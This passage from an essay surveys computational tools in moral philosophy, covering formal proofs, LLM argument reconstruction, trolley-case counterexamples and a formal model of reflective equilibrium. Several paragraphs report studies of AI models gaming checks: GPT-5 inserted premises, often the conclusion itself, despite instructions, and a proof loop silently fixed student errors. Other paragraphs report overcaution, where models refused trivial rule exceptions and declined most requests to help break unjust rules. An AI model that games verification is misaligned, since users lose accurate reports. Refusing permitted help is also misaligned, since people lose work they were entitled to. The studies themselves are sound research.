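The difficult step is from 4 to 5, because needing something does not obviously give me a right to it. To verify the argument in Isabelle, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated. One is that if something is possible, and I must regard it as good, then it ought to come about. Another amends Kant's principle that "ought implies can", so that whatever ought to come about also *ought* to be possible. A third is that someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when it is impossible. With these premises, the argument implies that nobody ought to interfere with my freedom and well-being,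 which is how Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define having a right to them.

Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop. A companion program also found a small model, with one individual, in which all the axioms hold. This check matters because any conclusion follows from axioms that contradict each other. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) adds that the formal steps correspond directly to Gewirth's own, so a reader can compare the two.

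The result shows that if the axioms are true, and "right", "good" and "interfere" mean what the definitions make them mean, then every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. Isabelle cannot check whether Gewirth meant the same things by these words, or whether the axioms are true. The axiom about interference looks doubtful. Read literally, it implies that whenever an illness or an earthquake makes someone's well-being impossible, some individual is interfering with it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they are not defending Gewirth's theory, but their work lets his critics identify exactly which premise they reject. For example, anyone who doubts that one person's needs create obligations for other people can now point to the axiom about goodness.

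### How well current models do

Ryu, Chu and colleagues ran the main recent evaluation in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026). They asked language models to reconstruct arguments on subjects such as economics, law and ethics, and used software to test whether the results were valid. The share of valid reconstructions ranged from 39% for an open model from Alibaba to 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its longest reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 52% without extended reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

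The researchers then built a system that corrects its own drafts. A model writes a reconstruction and translates it into logic, and a solver checks its validity and deletes premises that no proof uses. The model translates what is left back into English and judges whether it is accurate, complete and free of padding. If the draft fails, the model tries again. All the system's reconstructions passed the validity test. When a model compared them with GPT-5.2's best unaided attempts for faithfulness to the original text, it preferred GPT-5.2's in 48.8% of the comparisons that had a winner, so the system had almost no advantage in faithfulness. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both ran the system and judged the comparisons, although a human expert who reviewed a sample agreed with about 89% of its judgments.

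One of their examples shows how easily an argument can be made valid. The original argument is that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The first draft added a general premise that if two practices share this feature and we allow one, we should allow the other. The judging step rejected this premise as too general, since it would also apply to celibacy. The system accepted the second draft, which limited the premise to these two practices: if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar in this respect, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. But nobody can test the new premise against other cases, whereas readers could test the general one by looking for a practice that prevents the development of a potential human being and is still wrong. *ReviewScore* (2025), which describes an earlier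 version of the method, acknowledges that the conditional premises that make arguments valid are often trivially true.

About 41% of the premises in the system's 3,175 reconstructions were ones the original author had left unstated. The model supplied these premises, so they are the part of a reconstruction that a human most needs to check.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for errors that a proof checker would miss. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a model translated a problem and proved the answer in one go, it seldom cheated, and it usually reported failure when it could not find a proof. When the researchers separated translation and proof into two stages and told the models not to change the translation once the proof had begun, GPT-5 added premises anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the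 researchers analysed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added premises. Its errors were in the translation, so comparing the two stages could not reveal them.

The table applies the main errors that Kim and colleagues and Ryu and colleagues list to Singer's essay.

| Error | What it would look like | Does a validity check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "If we can prevent something very bad, we ought to", whatever the cost | No |
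| Reversed conditional | "If we ought to prevent something, we can do so at no significant cost" | Yes |
| Over-general premise | "No purchase beyond the necessities is morally significant" | No |
| Missing premise | Nothing to connect giving money with preventing starvation | Yes |
| Unneeded premise | "Britain spends more on Concorde than on the refugees" | No, but a solver can find that no proof uses it |
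| Invented premise | "Everyone in my position will give £5" | No |
| Conclusion as premise | "We ought to give the money away" | No |

Models can also repair a bad argument without mentioning it. *FaithformBench* (2026), a test of how faithfully models translate mathematical reasoning, uses the term "silent correction" for cases where an invalid step is given a true formal version. Experts who checked *LeanSide* (2026), a system that helps students write proofs, found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The most likely cause was a loop that kept revising the translation until the proof assistant accepted it, which sometimes fixed the student's mistake. Both findings come from mathematics, but a model could easily repair the £5 argument in the same way, by changing the conclusion to "if everyone gave £5, I would owe no more than £5". That argument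 is sound, as Singer says, and a user who saw only the approved version might think that the original was sound too.

In legal reasoning, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that models answering directly were more accurate than a strict solver, partly because they relied on assumptions that were not in the text. Without those assumptions, the solver often could not reach the same conclusions. In ethics, the unstated assumption is often what people disagree about, so the solver's failure to reach a conclusion can be more useful than the model's answer.

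Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a partial check on translation. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. On rules from two Texas legal codes, the meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the test as in rules that passed. The method detects meaning lost in translation, but it would probably miss the utilitarian reading of Singer, because that mistake comes before the translation starts. None of these tests measures how good an objection is, which is harder to do because there is no answer key.

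### Mapping a whole literature

Max Noichl's pilot study on the AI Impacts site took a broader, shallower approach, extracting positions from 1,025 papers. He collected open-access papers on the philosophy of AI, along with articles on AI from ten well-regarded journals. A small language model scanned them for phrases that might name a position, with results ranging from "naturalized moral psychology" to "schools of thought". GPT-4o then recorded what each paper argued for or against, using these phrases to keep its labels consistent. This produced 6,059 distinct positions.

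Noichl linked each paper to others with similar stances and to others on similar topics, and a program arranged them on a flat map. Papers that share a topic but disagree appear near each other in separate clusters. Supporters and opponents of the Chinese room argument, which holds that a computer could process Chinese perfectly without understanding it, form neighbouring clusters that also include each side's views on whether thinking is a kind of computation. Utilitarianism and virtue ethics also produced opposing clusters.

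The map looks sensible, but Noichl does not report how often GPT-4o's entries matched a human reader's. There are nearly six distinct positions per paper, so the same view may often appear under several names. Checking entries against their quoted passages won't reveal positions that the model missed. The map also records philosophers' conclusions but not their reasons, so two papers that reject utilitarianism for incompatible reasons can appear to agree. To distinguish them, a database would have to store the arguments themselves, as Clay's Pensatura project is meant to do. Each Pensatura record lists an argument's premises and includes a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so people can object to that claim too.

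## Finding counterexamples and thought experiments that test a principle

Once an argument is laid out in steps, the premise most worth attacking is usually the general one, because it covers cases its author never thought about. A counterexample to a moral principle is a case where the principle applies but its verdict seems wrong. Timmerman offers Lisa, who passes drowning children every day, as a counterexample to Singer's strong principle. The method is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back what you owe. Socrates asks about a friend who lent you a weapon while sane and wants it back after going mad. You owe him the weapon, but it would not be just to return it.

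People can look for cases that test a principle by systematically varying the features of a familiar case, or by asking colleagues, or now a language model, for many cases and throwing out the bad ones.

### Eight trolley cases

Philosophers have tested the doctrine of double effect, which allows some harms as side effects but not as means, by varying trolley cases. The traditional formulations in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* set four conditions, roughly these:

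1. The act is good in itself, or at least indifferent.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the harm.
3. The harm is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the harm.

The best-known evidence for the doctrine is a pair of cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one man. In Footbridge, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Many people think that turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is wrong. The doctrine accounts for this because the man on the side track dies as a side effect of saving the five, while hitting the man on the bridge is what saves them. But the cases also differ in that you lay hands on the victim only in Footbridge. This difference is a confound, because it might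 explain the verdicts by itself.

To separate the two features, we need a case for each missing combination. In Loop, you turn the trolley onto a side track that curves back towards the five. It would kill them from the other side, except that a heavy man on the loop will stop it. In Narrow Bridge, you run across a footbridge to reach an emergency brake, knowing that you will knock a man off the bridge to his death. Adding a third feature, whether you save five people or a rare wildflower (an example from the encyclopedia), makes eight cases.

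| Case | The man's death | How you cause it | Doctrine's verdict if you save five people | Doctrine's verdict if you save a wildflower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | From a distance | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Narrow Bridge | Side effect | By bodily contact | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Loop | Means | From a distance | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Footbridge | Means | By bodily contact | Forbidden | Forbidden |

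The wildflower cases are mostly useless as tests, because nobody thinks a flower is worth a life and so everyone agrees with the doctrine. Varying features mechanically produces many such cases. But the case in which someone turns the trolley to spare a flower raises a difficulty. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone might therefore say that this person intended the man's death and that a person who turned the trolley to spare the five did not, although the death plays the same part in both cases. If people decide what counts as a means partly by deciding what is wrong, then whether something is a means cannot explain why it is wrong.

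Loop, which Judith Jarvis Thomson presented in 1985, is difficult for the doctrine to explain. Condition 3 forbids you to turn the trolley because you need it to hit the man, yet to many philosophers this seems no worse than turning it in Switch. A few extra metres of track behind the man can hardly make the difference. *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Trolley Problem* (Kaufman, 2016) reports that moral philosophers widely believe the case refutes the doctrine as an explanation of the trolley verdicts.

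A defender could turn to Warren Quinn's version of the doctrine, which allows harming people as a means but requires a greater benefit to justify it. This does not help, because Loop and Footbridge offer the same benefit, so saving five lives would justify the harm in both cases or in neither. Alternatively, the defender could reject the verdict on Loop. Thomson concluded in 2008 that a bystander may not turn the trolley even in Switch, and anyone who agrees with her has no reason to think turning it is permissible in Loop.

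Critics of the doctrine still have to explain why Footbridge seems wrong. If bodily contact explains it, Narrow Bridge should seem wrong too, so the next step is to ask people about that case.

### Asking a model for cases and throwing most of them out

In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models play a game in which one player defines a concept, the other offers a counterexample, the first repairs the definition, and so on. The games began with simple definitions of 20 concepts, including friendship, lying and consent. In the main version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides for ten rounds.

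The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then rated 60 of its counterexamples. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus, acting as judge, accepted 60% of the same ones. Everybody accepted the case of a stressed professional poker player as a counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, since the player is not having fun but poker is still a game. Everybody rejected a case about a rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away. It was meant to show that neighbours need not be close, but two miles can be close in the country. The raters also often disagreed with one another, and pairs of them gave the same verdict on between 57% and 78% of the cases.

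The counterexamples got worse as the games went on. By Opus's lenient standard, 69% of the first ones were valid, compared with 17% to 30% of those from the sixth round onwards. In games of 50 rounds between models from three companies, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95 and stopped becoming more accurate after the second repair. The repairs mostly added exceptions for special cases. Users would probably do better to ask a model for several objections to one wording and repair it themselves than to let the model continue alone. These results are about definitions, and moral principles may be harder to attack because people disagree about verdicts as well as words.

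Prompts for generating moral cases are often unsuited to finding counterexamples. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for several parties with conflicting interests, a neutral tone and no obviously correct answer. The researchers generated 600 dilemmas and kept 60 for a study of persuasion. A counterexample also needs a neutral tone, but its correct answer should be fairly obvious, because otherwise its conflict with the principle is only weak evidence against the principle.

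Cases that pass this test still have to pass four filters.

A thought experiment must describe a possible case, with details that fit together. If a model writes a version of Loop in which the side track ends at a buffer, hitting the man saves nobody, so his death is no longer a means to saving the others.

A relevant counterexample meets the principle's conditions, and many proposed ones do not. Suppose a doctor treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, foreseeing the death but not intending it. This is not a counterexample to the doctrine of double effect, because the doctrine already forbids it. Its fourth condition requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the harm, and relief from a passing pain does not justify a death.

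A counterexample from a model may already be in the literature. An old case can still refute a principle, but a user who does not recognise a runaway mine cart as a version of the trolley problem may miss decades of replies. Models are poor at checking for this. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, in conflict with human experts. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the prompt swung the accuracy of such judges. Both tested scientific ideas, not moral cases. A person can get round the problem by searching for the structure of a case (for example, a death that is a means but happens at a distance) instead of its story.

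A good test case has no confounds, including loaded wording. For example, calling the man on the bridge a "victim" whom you "sacrifice" builds the verdict into the description.

The largest test of such filters is *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write requests for help in breaking rules that do not deserve obedience. The most common failure in early versions was that the person in the story wanted to challenge the rule through a complaint or a lawyer rather than break it. Automated checks then removed stories that made no sense, stories in which the person planned something like forgery, which is a separate reason to refuse, and any case where a reasonable person could defend the rule. Two human reviewers had passed 83% and 84% of a pilot sample of 100. After the checks, each passed 98% of a sample of 200 from the final set of 1,290.

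A model can also combine both ways of searching by filling in a grid that a person designed. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 50 scenarios in eight versions each. The versions varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the person acted or failed to act. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects, so the researchers generated the two kinds separately and supervised that stage.

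Even so, some labels look wrong. In one story, an architect named Noor renovates a park, depriving residents of a place they love. The story describes this loss as a means of improving the park. Closing the park may be necessary for the work, but the residents' disappointment contributes nothing to it. The story counts as a means case mainly because it contains the words "as a means to". When 100 people rated a sample of the cases, whether the harm was a means or a side effect changed their permissibility ratings by only 0.09, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm would have happened anyway. Unclear cases could partly explain the smaller effect.

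### Whether models notice that a rule has gone wrong

To propose a counterexample, a model has to notice when following a rule gives the wrong answer. Jin, Levine and colleagues tested this in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) with 148 short stories about rules against jumping the queue, interfering with other people's property, and "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. They invented the third rule so that models could not have read about it. The stories differed in whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would gain and who would lose. Of the people asked, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without queuing, but only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours do the same.

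The models had to predict the majority's verdict. They were scored on F1, which accounts for both wrongly forbidding and wrongly allowing an action and reaches 100 for perfect prediction. Random guessing scored 49 and OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 54. In almost all of its mistakes, InstructGPT forbade something that most people allowed. Its explanations usually quoted the rule and ignored the new facts. For example, it enforced a ban on cannonball jumps that was meant to protect an art class, even on a day with no art class. Its score rose to 64 when the researchers prompted it to work out the rule's purpose and who stood to gain or lose before answering.

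Stronger models still applied rules strictly when researchers asked them to act. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) gave 303 people and models from four companies six everyday scenarios. In one, a friend has asked you to buy flour for a birthday cake for no more than $10, and it costs $10.01. Ninety-two percent of the people bought it. The models nearly always refused to make exceptions, however small. GPT-4o refused even when told to reason as a consequentialist, saying that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Training on 50 examples of people's explanations made OpenAI's models behave more like the participants, including in scenarios the training had not covered.

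A model can recognize an exception to a rule and still refuse to act on it. In the study by Pattison and colleagues, 18 configurations of models released by early 2026 declined to help in about three-quarters of the cases where the rule did not deserve obedience. In more than half of those refusals, they had discussed the reasons against the rule. The true share is probably lower, because the model that classified the answers credited others with such discussion more readily than human reviewers did. Still, the result suggests that a user looking for counterexamples should ask whether a rule gives the right answer in a case, rather than ask for help breaking it.

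The models might also be repeating verdicts from their training data. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested this with stories in which a rule's wording and purpose conflict, such as one about a guide dog in a restaurant that bans dogs because noisy pets disturb diners. They compared published stories with new ones that they wrote after the models' training had ended. On both sets, the models' verdicts on whether someone had broken the rule closely followed those of 115 people. However, the new stories are near copies of the old, with a naughty monkey in one set and a squawking parrot in the other. The test rules out word-for-word recall, but does not show how models would do on a case with an unfamiliar structure.

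### Machines that propose and people who judge

The philosopher David Enoch has discussed a more ambitious proposal, in which AI systems generate moral hypotheses and people judge them. These hypotheses could be whole principles as well as cases. The proposal is attractive because where an idea comes from has no bearing on whether it is true, so people can test ideas from a source they do not trust. This lets them avoid moral deference, which means adopting a moral belief on another's word without grasping the reasons for it.

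Suppose that a model, shown the verdicts on Switch, Loop and Footbridge, suggests that you may redirect an existing danger but may not create a new one. This principle, versions of which Thomson defended, fits all three verdicts. It forbids you to run across Narrow Bridge, because knocking the man off puts him in a new danger, while double effect lets you run. Someone who judges that you may run should reject the model's principle, and someone who judges that you may not has a reason to prefer it to double effect. The model contributed the principle and perhaps the case, but the person judged the case.

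There is some evidence that models think of things that people leave out. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had 11 models list the points that a good analysis of a given dilemma should cover, as philosophers had already done. They compared each model's lists with the philosophers' on 100 dilemmas and found 5,748 points that only the model had and 2,542 that only the philosophers had, even though they had chosen dilemmas that seemed likely to favour the philosophers. But a list can gain unique points by including minor ones, so the count doesn't measure quality. One of the models, GPT-5.4, also helped to decide which points were unique, and its own lists came out furthest ahead.

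The proposal relies on people being able to judge what the model gives them. A model can produce principles much faster than people can test them, so someone has to choose which to test, and if the model chooses, it influences the result even without giving a verdict. People may also accept a principle because the model presents it alongside cases that support it. A user can guard against this by asking for the strongest counterexamples to each principle and judging them before reading the model's verdict. The method would also miss any moral truths that are too complicated for people to test against their intuitions.

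### When the case is strange

A defender of a principle can always reply that a bizarre case shows the limits of our intuitions rather than a fault in the principle. People form their moral judgments in ordinary life, where nobody can be certain that a man's body would stop a trolley. Readers of Footbridge who doubt that it would may be judging a different case, in which the push kills a sixth person and saves nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives reasons to doubt that verdicts on such an abstract problem can guide the programming of self-driving cars. The bystander at the switch has no special duties to anyone, whereas a car may have duties to its passengers. Pedestrians on a pavement also have not accepted the risks that drivers have.

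One reply is that a principle stated without restrictions covers strange cases too. A defender may restrict it, but needs a reason other than that the case is inconvenient. Another reply is that strange cases remove the uncertainty, relationships and laws that come with real ones, so that philosophers can see what one feature does alone. And as with Lisa and the pond, anyone who dismisses Loop as too artificial must also dismiss Switch and Footbridge, which were the evidence for double effect. The doctrine would still have support from more realistic pairs, such as the bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale and the bomber who hits a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die.

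A strange case therefore counts for more if people reach the same verdict in less strange versions of it. A model can quickly move a case to a hospital, a flood or a warehouse and change the names and numbers. If people's verdicts stay the same, the oddity of the original probably didn't cause them. The rewritten versions also need checking against the four filters, because small changes can matter. In the study by Nunes and colleagues, the new stories were near copies of the old ones, yet people gave the wording of a rule slightly less weight in them, which the researchers had not expected.

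## Bringing judgments and principles into agreement by computation

A good counterexample shows a person that their views conflict, but not how to resolve the conflict. Someone who accepts Singer's strong principle and also thinks that Lisa may go to the theatre has to give up one or the other. In the method of reflective equilibrium, people adjust their judgments and principles until they fit together, but philosophers who recommend the method have rarely said how to measure the fit. Beisbart and colleagues defined the fit precisely enough for a computer to make the adjustments.

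### Sentences, commitments and theories

Their formal model represents a topic as a finite pool of sentences and their negations. For trolley cases, the pool might include "It is obligatory to save the largest number of lives possible" and a verdict on each case. A list of valid arguments records which sentences follow from which others. The pool and the arguments stay the same throughout.

A person's commitments are the sentences she accepts. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still contradict each other indirectly, through the arguments. She may also have no view on some sentences. Commitments can be general claims as well as judgments about particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Rawls as saying that people have considered judgments at all levels of generality.

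A theory is any set of sentences from the pool that is consistent once the arguments are taken into account. These sentences are the theory's principles, and its content is everything that follows from them, including the principles themselves. A principle does not have to be general. If I reason from "Lisa may go to the theatre", that sentence is one of my principles.

### The three scores

The formal model grades each combination of commitments and theory on three scales, each with a maximum of 1. In the formulas, *N* is the number of sentences in the pool, not counting negations.

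Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts costs 1 point, and so does each commitment that it fails to imply. Each sentence that the theory implies but the person does not accept costs 0.3, which gives her a reason to accept the consequences of what she already believes. If the total penalty is *D*, then

account = 1 − (*D*/*N*)²

Systematicity rewards theories that derive a lot from a little. For a theory with *k* principles and *m* sentences in its content,

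systematicity = 1 − ((*k* − 1)/*m*)²

An empty theory scores 0.

Faithfulness measures how much of her starting point the person has kept. If she has dropped or reversed *L* of her initial commitments, then

faithfulness = 1 − (*L*/*N*)²

Adding new commitments costs nothing here.

The squares make small departures cheap and large ones expensive. The achievement function, which gives the overall score, is a weighted sum of the three. Beisbart and colleagues used these weights in their examples:

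achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The person starts with her initial commitments and an arbitrary theory, then repeats two steps. First she keeps her commitments and chooses the theory with the highest achievement. Then she keeps that theory and chooses the commitments with the highest achievement. If several options tie for best, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random. She stops when neither step changes anything.

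This always happens eventually. At every step she can keep her current view, and she changes it only when that raises the score. A finite pool allows only finitely many combinations, so the score can't keep rising forever.

The best end point is a full equilibrium, in which achievement is as high as it can be from that starting point and the commitments are exactly the content of the theory.

### Maya gives up a judgment

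Suppose that Maya, a student, has read Singer and Timmerman. Her pool has four sentences:

- Principle: if you can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything comparably important, you must.
- Pond: you must save the drowning child.
- Aid: you must give your spare money to famine relief.
- Lisa: Lisa must keep rescuing children and never go to the theatre.

Principle implies the other three, so anyone who rejects one of them must reject Principle. Maya accepts Pond and Aid, rejects Lisa, and has no view yet about Principle.

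She first looks for a theory. If she chooses Principle, she gets a penalty of 0.3 because she does not yet accept it and a penalty of 1 because it contradicts her judgment about Lisa. Her account score is 1 − (1.3/4)², or 0.894. The table compares Principle with three other theories, first under the paper's weights and then under weights that favour account (0.6 for account, 0.1 for systematicity and 0.3 for faithfulness).

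| Maya's theory | Account | Systematicity | Achievement, paper's weights | Achievement, account-heavy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | 0.894 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Pond | 0.750 | 1 | 0.913 | 0.850 |
| Pond and Aid | 0.938 | 0.750 | 0.841 | 0.938 |
| Pond, Aid and not-Lisa | 0.994 | 0.750 | 0.861 | 0.972 |

Under the paper's weights, Maya chooses Principle and then reconsiders her commitments. If she accepts Principle but still thinks that Lisa may go to the theatre, her account score is 1 − (1/4)², or 0.9375, and her faithfulness score is 1. If she changes her mind about Lisa, the two scores swap. Account has more weight than faithfulness, so she changes her mind, which gives her an achievement of 0.994 instead of 0.978. She now accepts all four sentences, and another round changes nothing. She has reached a full equilibrium in which she no longer accepts the judgment behind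 Timmerman's counterexample.

Under the account-heavy weights, her best theory is the list of her three verdicts. These imply that Principle is false, so she accepts Timmerman's counterexample and rejects Principle. She stops there, having kept every judgment she started with.

Maya's achievement at that point is 0.975. Even under the account-heavy weights, she would have scored higher, 0.981, by accepting Principle and giving up her judgment about Lisa. She never reaches that position because she would have to change her theory and her commitments at the same time, and the procedure changes only one at a time.

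Under the formulas for this pool, Maya gives up the counterexample, her judgment about Lisa, exactly when account has more weight than faithfulness and systematicity has more than two-fifths of the weight of account. Both conditions concern only the relative weights, not the details of the pond and theatre cases.

### Do people end up somewhere good, and in the same place?

Beisbart and colleagues tested the procedure on a pool of seven sentences in which two rival principles each implied four others. From 500 random starting points, 95% of runs ended with the highest possible achievement, and 75% of those were full equilibria. With their four main examples and randomly varied weights, the figures were 88% and 65%.

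Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tried far more conditions in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They generated 200 random sets of arguments on pools of six to nine sentences (not counting negations), with 20 random starting points for each size of pool, and ran the procedure under 36 combinations of weights. In the original version of the formal model, 76% of the end points had the highest possible achievement. This share was 97% when systematicity had a weight of 0.8, 31% when account did, and 59% under the account-heavy weights that left Maya stuck. The procedure also found only 49% of the best possible states, mostly because many starting points have several such states.

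The procedure unrealistically has the person compare every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step. Nelson Goodman originally described piecemeal repairs. When Freivogel and Cacean allowed only one sentence to change at a time, the share of end points with the highest achievement fell to 33%, and it fell further as the pool grew.

The results on consistency were better. About 55% of the random starting points were already consistent. Freivogel and Cacean judged the procedure satisfactory at removing inconsistencies and avoiding new ones, especially when account had more weight than faithfulness. Full equilibria were rather rare overall. They concluded that the results depend too much on the set-up to support a general verdict on the method.

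The procedure can also lead the same person to different results. In one example by Beisbart and colleagues, a person starts with five judgments. Two fit one principle, two fit another, and the fifth fits both. She ends up keeping three, and a random tie-break decides which.

Two people with different starting points agree even less often. Simulations on 13,000 random sets of arguments, with two random starting points for each, included 2,444 pairs in which both people had exactly one full equilibrium to reach. They reached the same one in 648 of these pairs, about 27%. Agreement did increase in a weaker sense, since one person could hold both sets of views without contradiction in 7% of the pairs of starting points and 31% of the pairs of end points. The procedure also eliminated many views, with 870 different starting points leading to 22 different full equilibria in a typical pool. But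 for every sentence in every pool, some full equilibria included it and others included its negation.

Random starting points probably make agreement look harder than it is, since two people who grew up in the same society already agree about a great deal. But in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a rival model that guarantees every person an equilibrium and restricts how people deliberate, and they still found it surprisingly difficult for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria. So disagreement between two careful people after long reflection is only weak evidence that either of them reasoned badly.

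### Constraint satisfaction and belief revision

The Canadian philosopher Paul Thagard had earlier treated coherence as a problem of satisfying constraints. His approach starts with a set of claims connected by weighted links. A positive link joins claims that support each other, and a negative link joins claims that conflict. A positive link is satisfied when its two claims are both accepted or both rejected, and a negative link is satisfied when one is accepted and the other rejected. The task is to accept or reject each claim so that the satisfied links have the greatest total weight. A claim can also have a weight of its own, which counts toward the total only if the person accepts it.

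Suppose that Principle's links to Pond and Aid have a weight of 2 each, its conflict with Maya's judgment about Lisa has a weight of 5, and each of her three judgments has a weight of 3. Accepting Principle and giving up the judgment about Lisa satisfies a total weight of 15. Rejecting Principle satisfies 14, and keeping everything satisfies 13. If Maya is surer about Lisa than about anything else, and that judgment has a weight of 5 instead, rejecting Principle satisfies the most weight, 16 compared with 15 for each of the other options.

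The formal model does not represent this kind of confidence, although Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add. They object that Thagard's approach does not separate a person's commitments from the theory meant to explain them. Thagard's approach can still favor a principle that supports many judgments, because each link between the principle and a judgment adds to the total when a person accepts both.

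Logicians have studied the narrower question of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one arrives. In the standard answer, the AGM theory of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, a person accepts the new belief and gives up only as many old ones as consistency requires. If Maya comes to accept Principle after judging that Lisa may go to the theatre, she must drop the judgment. If she held Principle first and then accepted the judgment on reading Timmerman, she must drop Principle. Favouring the new belief is reasonable when it is an observation. Reflective equilibrium gives new beliefs no special standing, since the order in which Maya read two articles has no bearing on which of them is right.

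### Bad starting points and convenient weights

An old complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it can make bad views coherent. The problem is serious in the formal model because its scores depend only on which sentences follow from which. If Principle were the doctrine that members of some ethnic group do not matter morally, and the other three sentences were applications of it, a man who accepted two of the applications but made an exception for his neighbour would be in Maya's position. Under the paper's weights, he would adopt the doctrine and give up the exception, his only decent judgment.

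Defenders of the method can reply that a bigot's prejudices should never have been included, since it starts from considered judgments. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, uses the term "filtration" for removing all other judgments. Filtration helps exclude outbursts, but not the prejudices of a bigot who is calm, well rested and has nothing to gain.

Background theories are a better defence. Beisbart and colleagues suggest adding them to the formal model either by including arguments that are valid only given those theories, or by adding a fixed theory that neither commitments nor principles may contradict. If the man's doctrine depends on a false claim about biology, a fixed theory containing the relevant science rules it out. If he does not care about the group, there may be no fact for him to get wrong. The objection then stands, though it also applies to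 every other method that starts from what people already believe.

A newer worry is that the weights decide the result, as they did for Maya, and the problem is worse with a more ordinary starting point. Suppose Tom thinks that you must save the child in the pond, that you need not give your spare money to famine relief, and that Lisa may go to the theatre. With the same four sentences and the paper's weights, Tom's best theory is Pond alone. He then gives up his other two judgments because the theory does not imply them, leaving him with no view on famine relief or Lisa. This state ties for the highest achievement with three others, in one of which he accepts Singer's principle in full. Hardly anyone would regard that as the result of careful reflection on Tom's views.

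Much of the trouble comes from how the formal model measures systematicity. Any theory with a single principle gets a perfect score, so Pond, which implies only itself, scores as well as a principle that covers every case in the pool. Freivogel and Cacean identify this flaw and compare several replacement measures, none of which has all the properties they want. They also note that the original paper doesn't justify the squares in the formulas. They proved that in versions of the model without the squares, the best states always match theory and commitments perfectly if account outweighs faithfulness, and keep every initial commitment if faithfulness outweighs account.

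Beisbart and colleagues do not claim to know the right weights, but they consider three ways to choose them. Defenders of the method could look for the weights that give the most plausible results and treat those as part of the method. The weights could also depend on the topic, or each person could choose their own. The last option describes how people reason, but the method would then give little guidance, because someone who wanted to keep the judgment about Lisa could pick weights that protected it.

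Whether reflective equilibrium is too conservative, as the philosopher Richard Brandt and others have complained, also depends on these weights. More weight on faithfulness makes the method more conservative by definition. In simulations from *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (Freivogel 2024), the formal model does clearly better than deliberately conservative procedures under some weights, generally those that favour account and systematicity.

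Reporting a range of weights instead of one set partly answers the worry. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if two sets of weights lead to the same steps, with no random choices, then so does every mixture of them. Someone can therefore test a few extreme settings and learn about everything between them. Maya could report that her conclusion holds for any weights that satisfy the two conditions given earlier. A reader who cares more about keeping firm judgments would then know that her result does not cover their weights. People who reason informally make the same trade-offs, usually without saying so, and nobody can test how much their conclusions depend on those trade-offs.

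### Letting a language model prepare the inputs

To use the formal model on a real question, someone has to write the pool of sentences and list the arguments. One reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needed 25 sentences, not counting negations. A language model could draft these sentences in seconds and suggest which ones follow from which.

Errors at this stage can change the result. Suppose a language model enters Maya's judgment about Lisa twice in different words and marks the two versions as equivalent. Her views have not changed, but the pool now has five sentences, and Principle contradicts two of her commitments instead of one. Under the paper's weights, her best theory now combines the judgment about Lisa with either Pond or Aid. Later steps remove whichever of the two she chose, and she ends with a single principle, that Lisa may go to the theatre.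 She has rejected Singer's principle and no longer has any view about the child in the pond. Such duplicates are a realistic risk, and they may also have inflated the number of positions in Max Noichl's map of philosophical papers.

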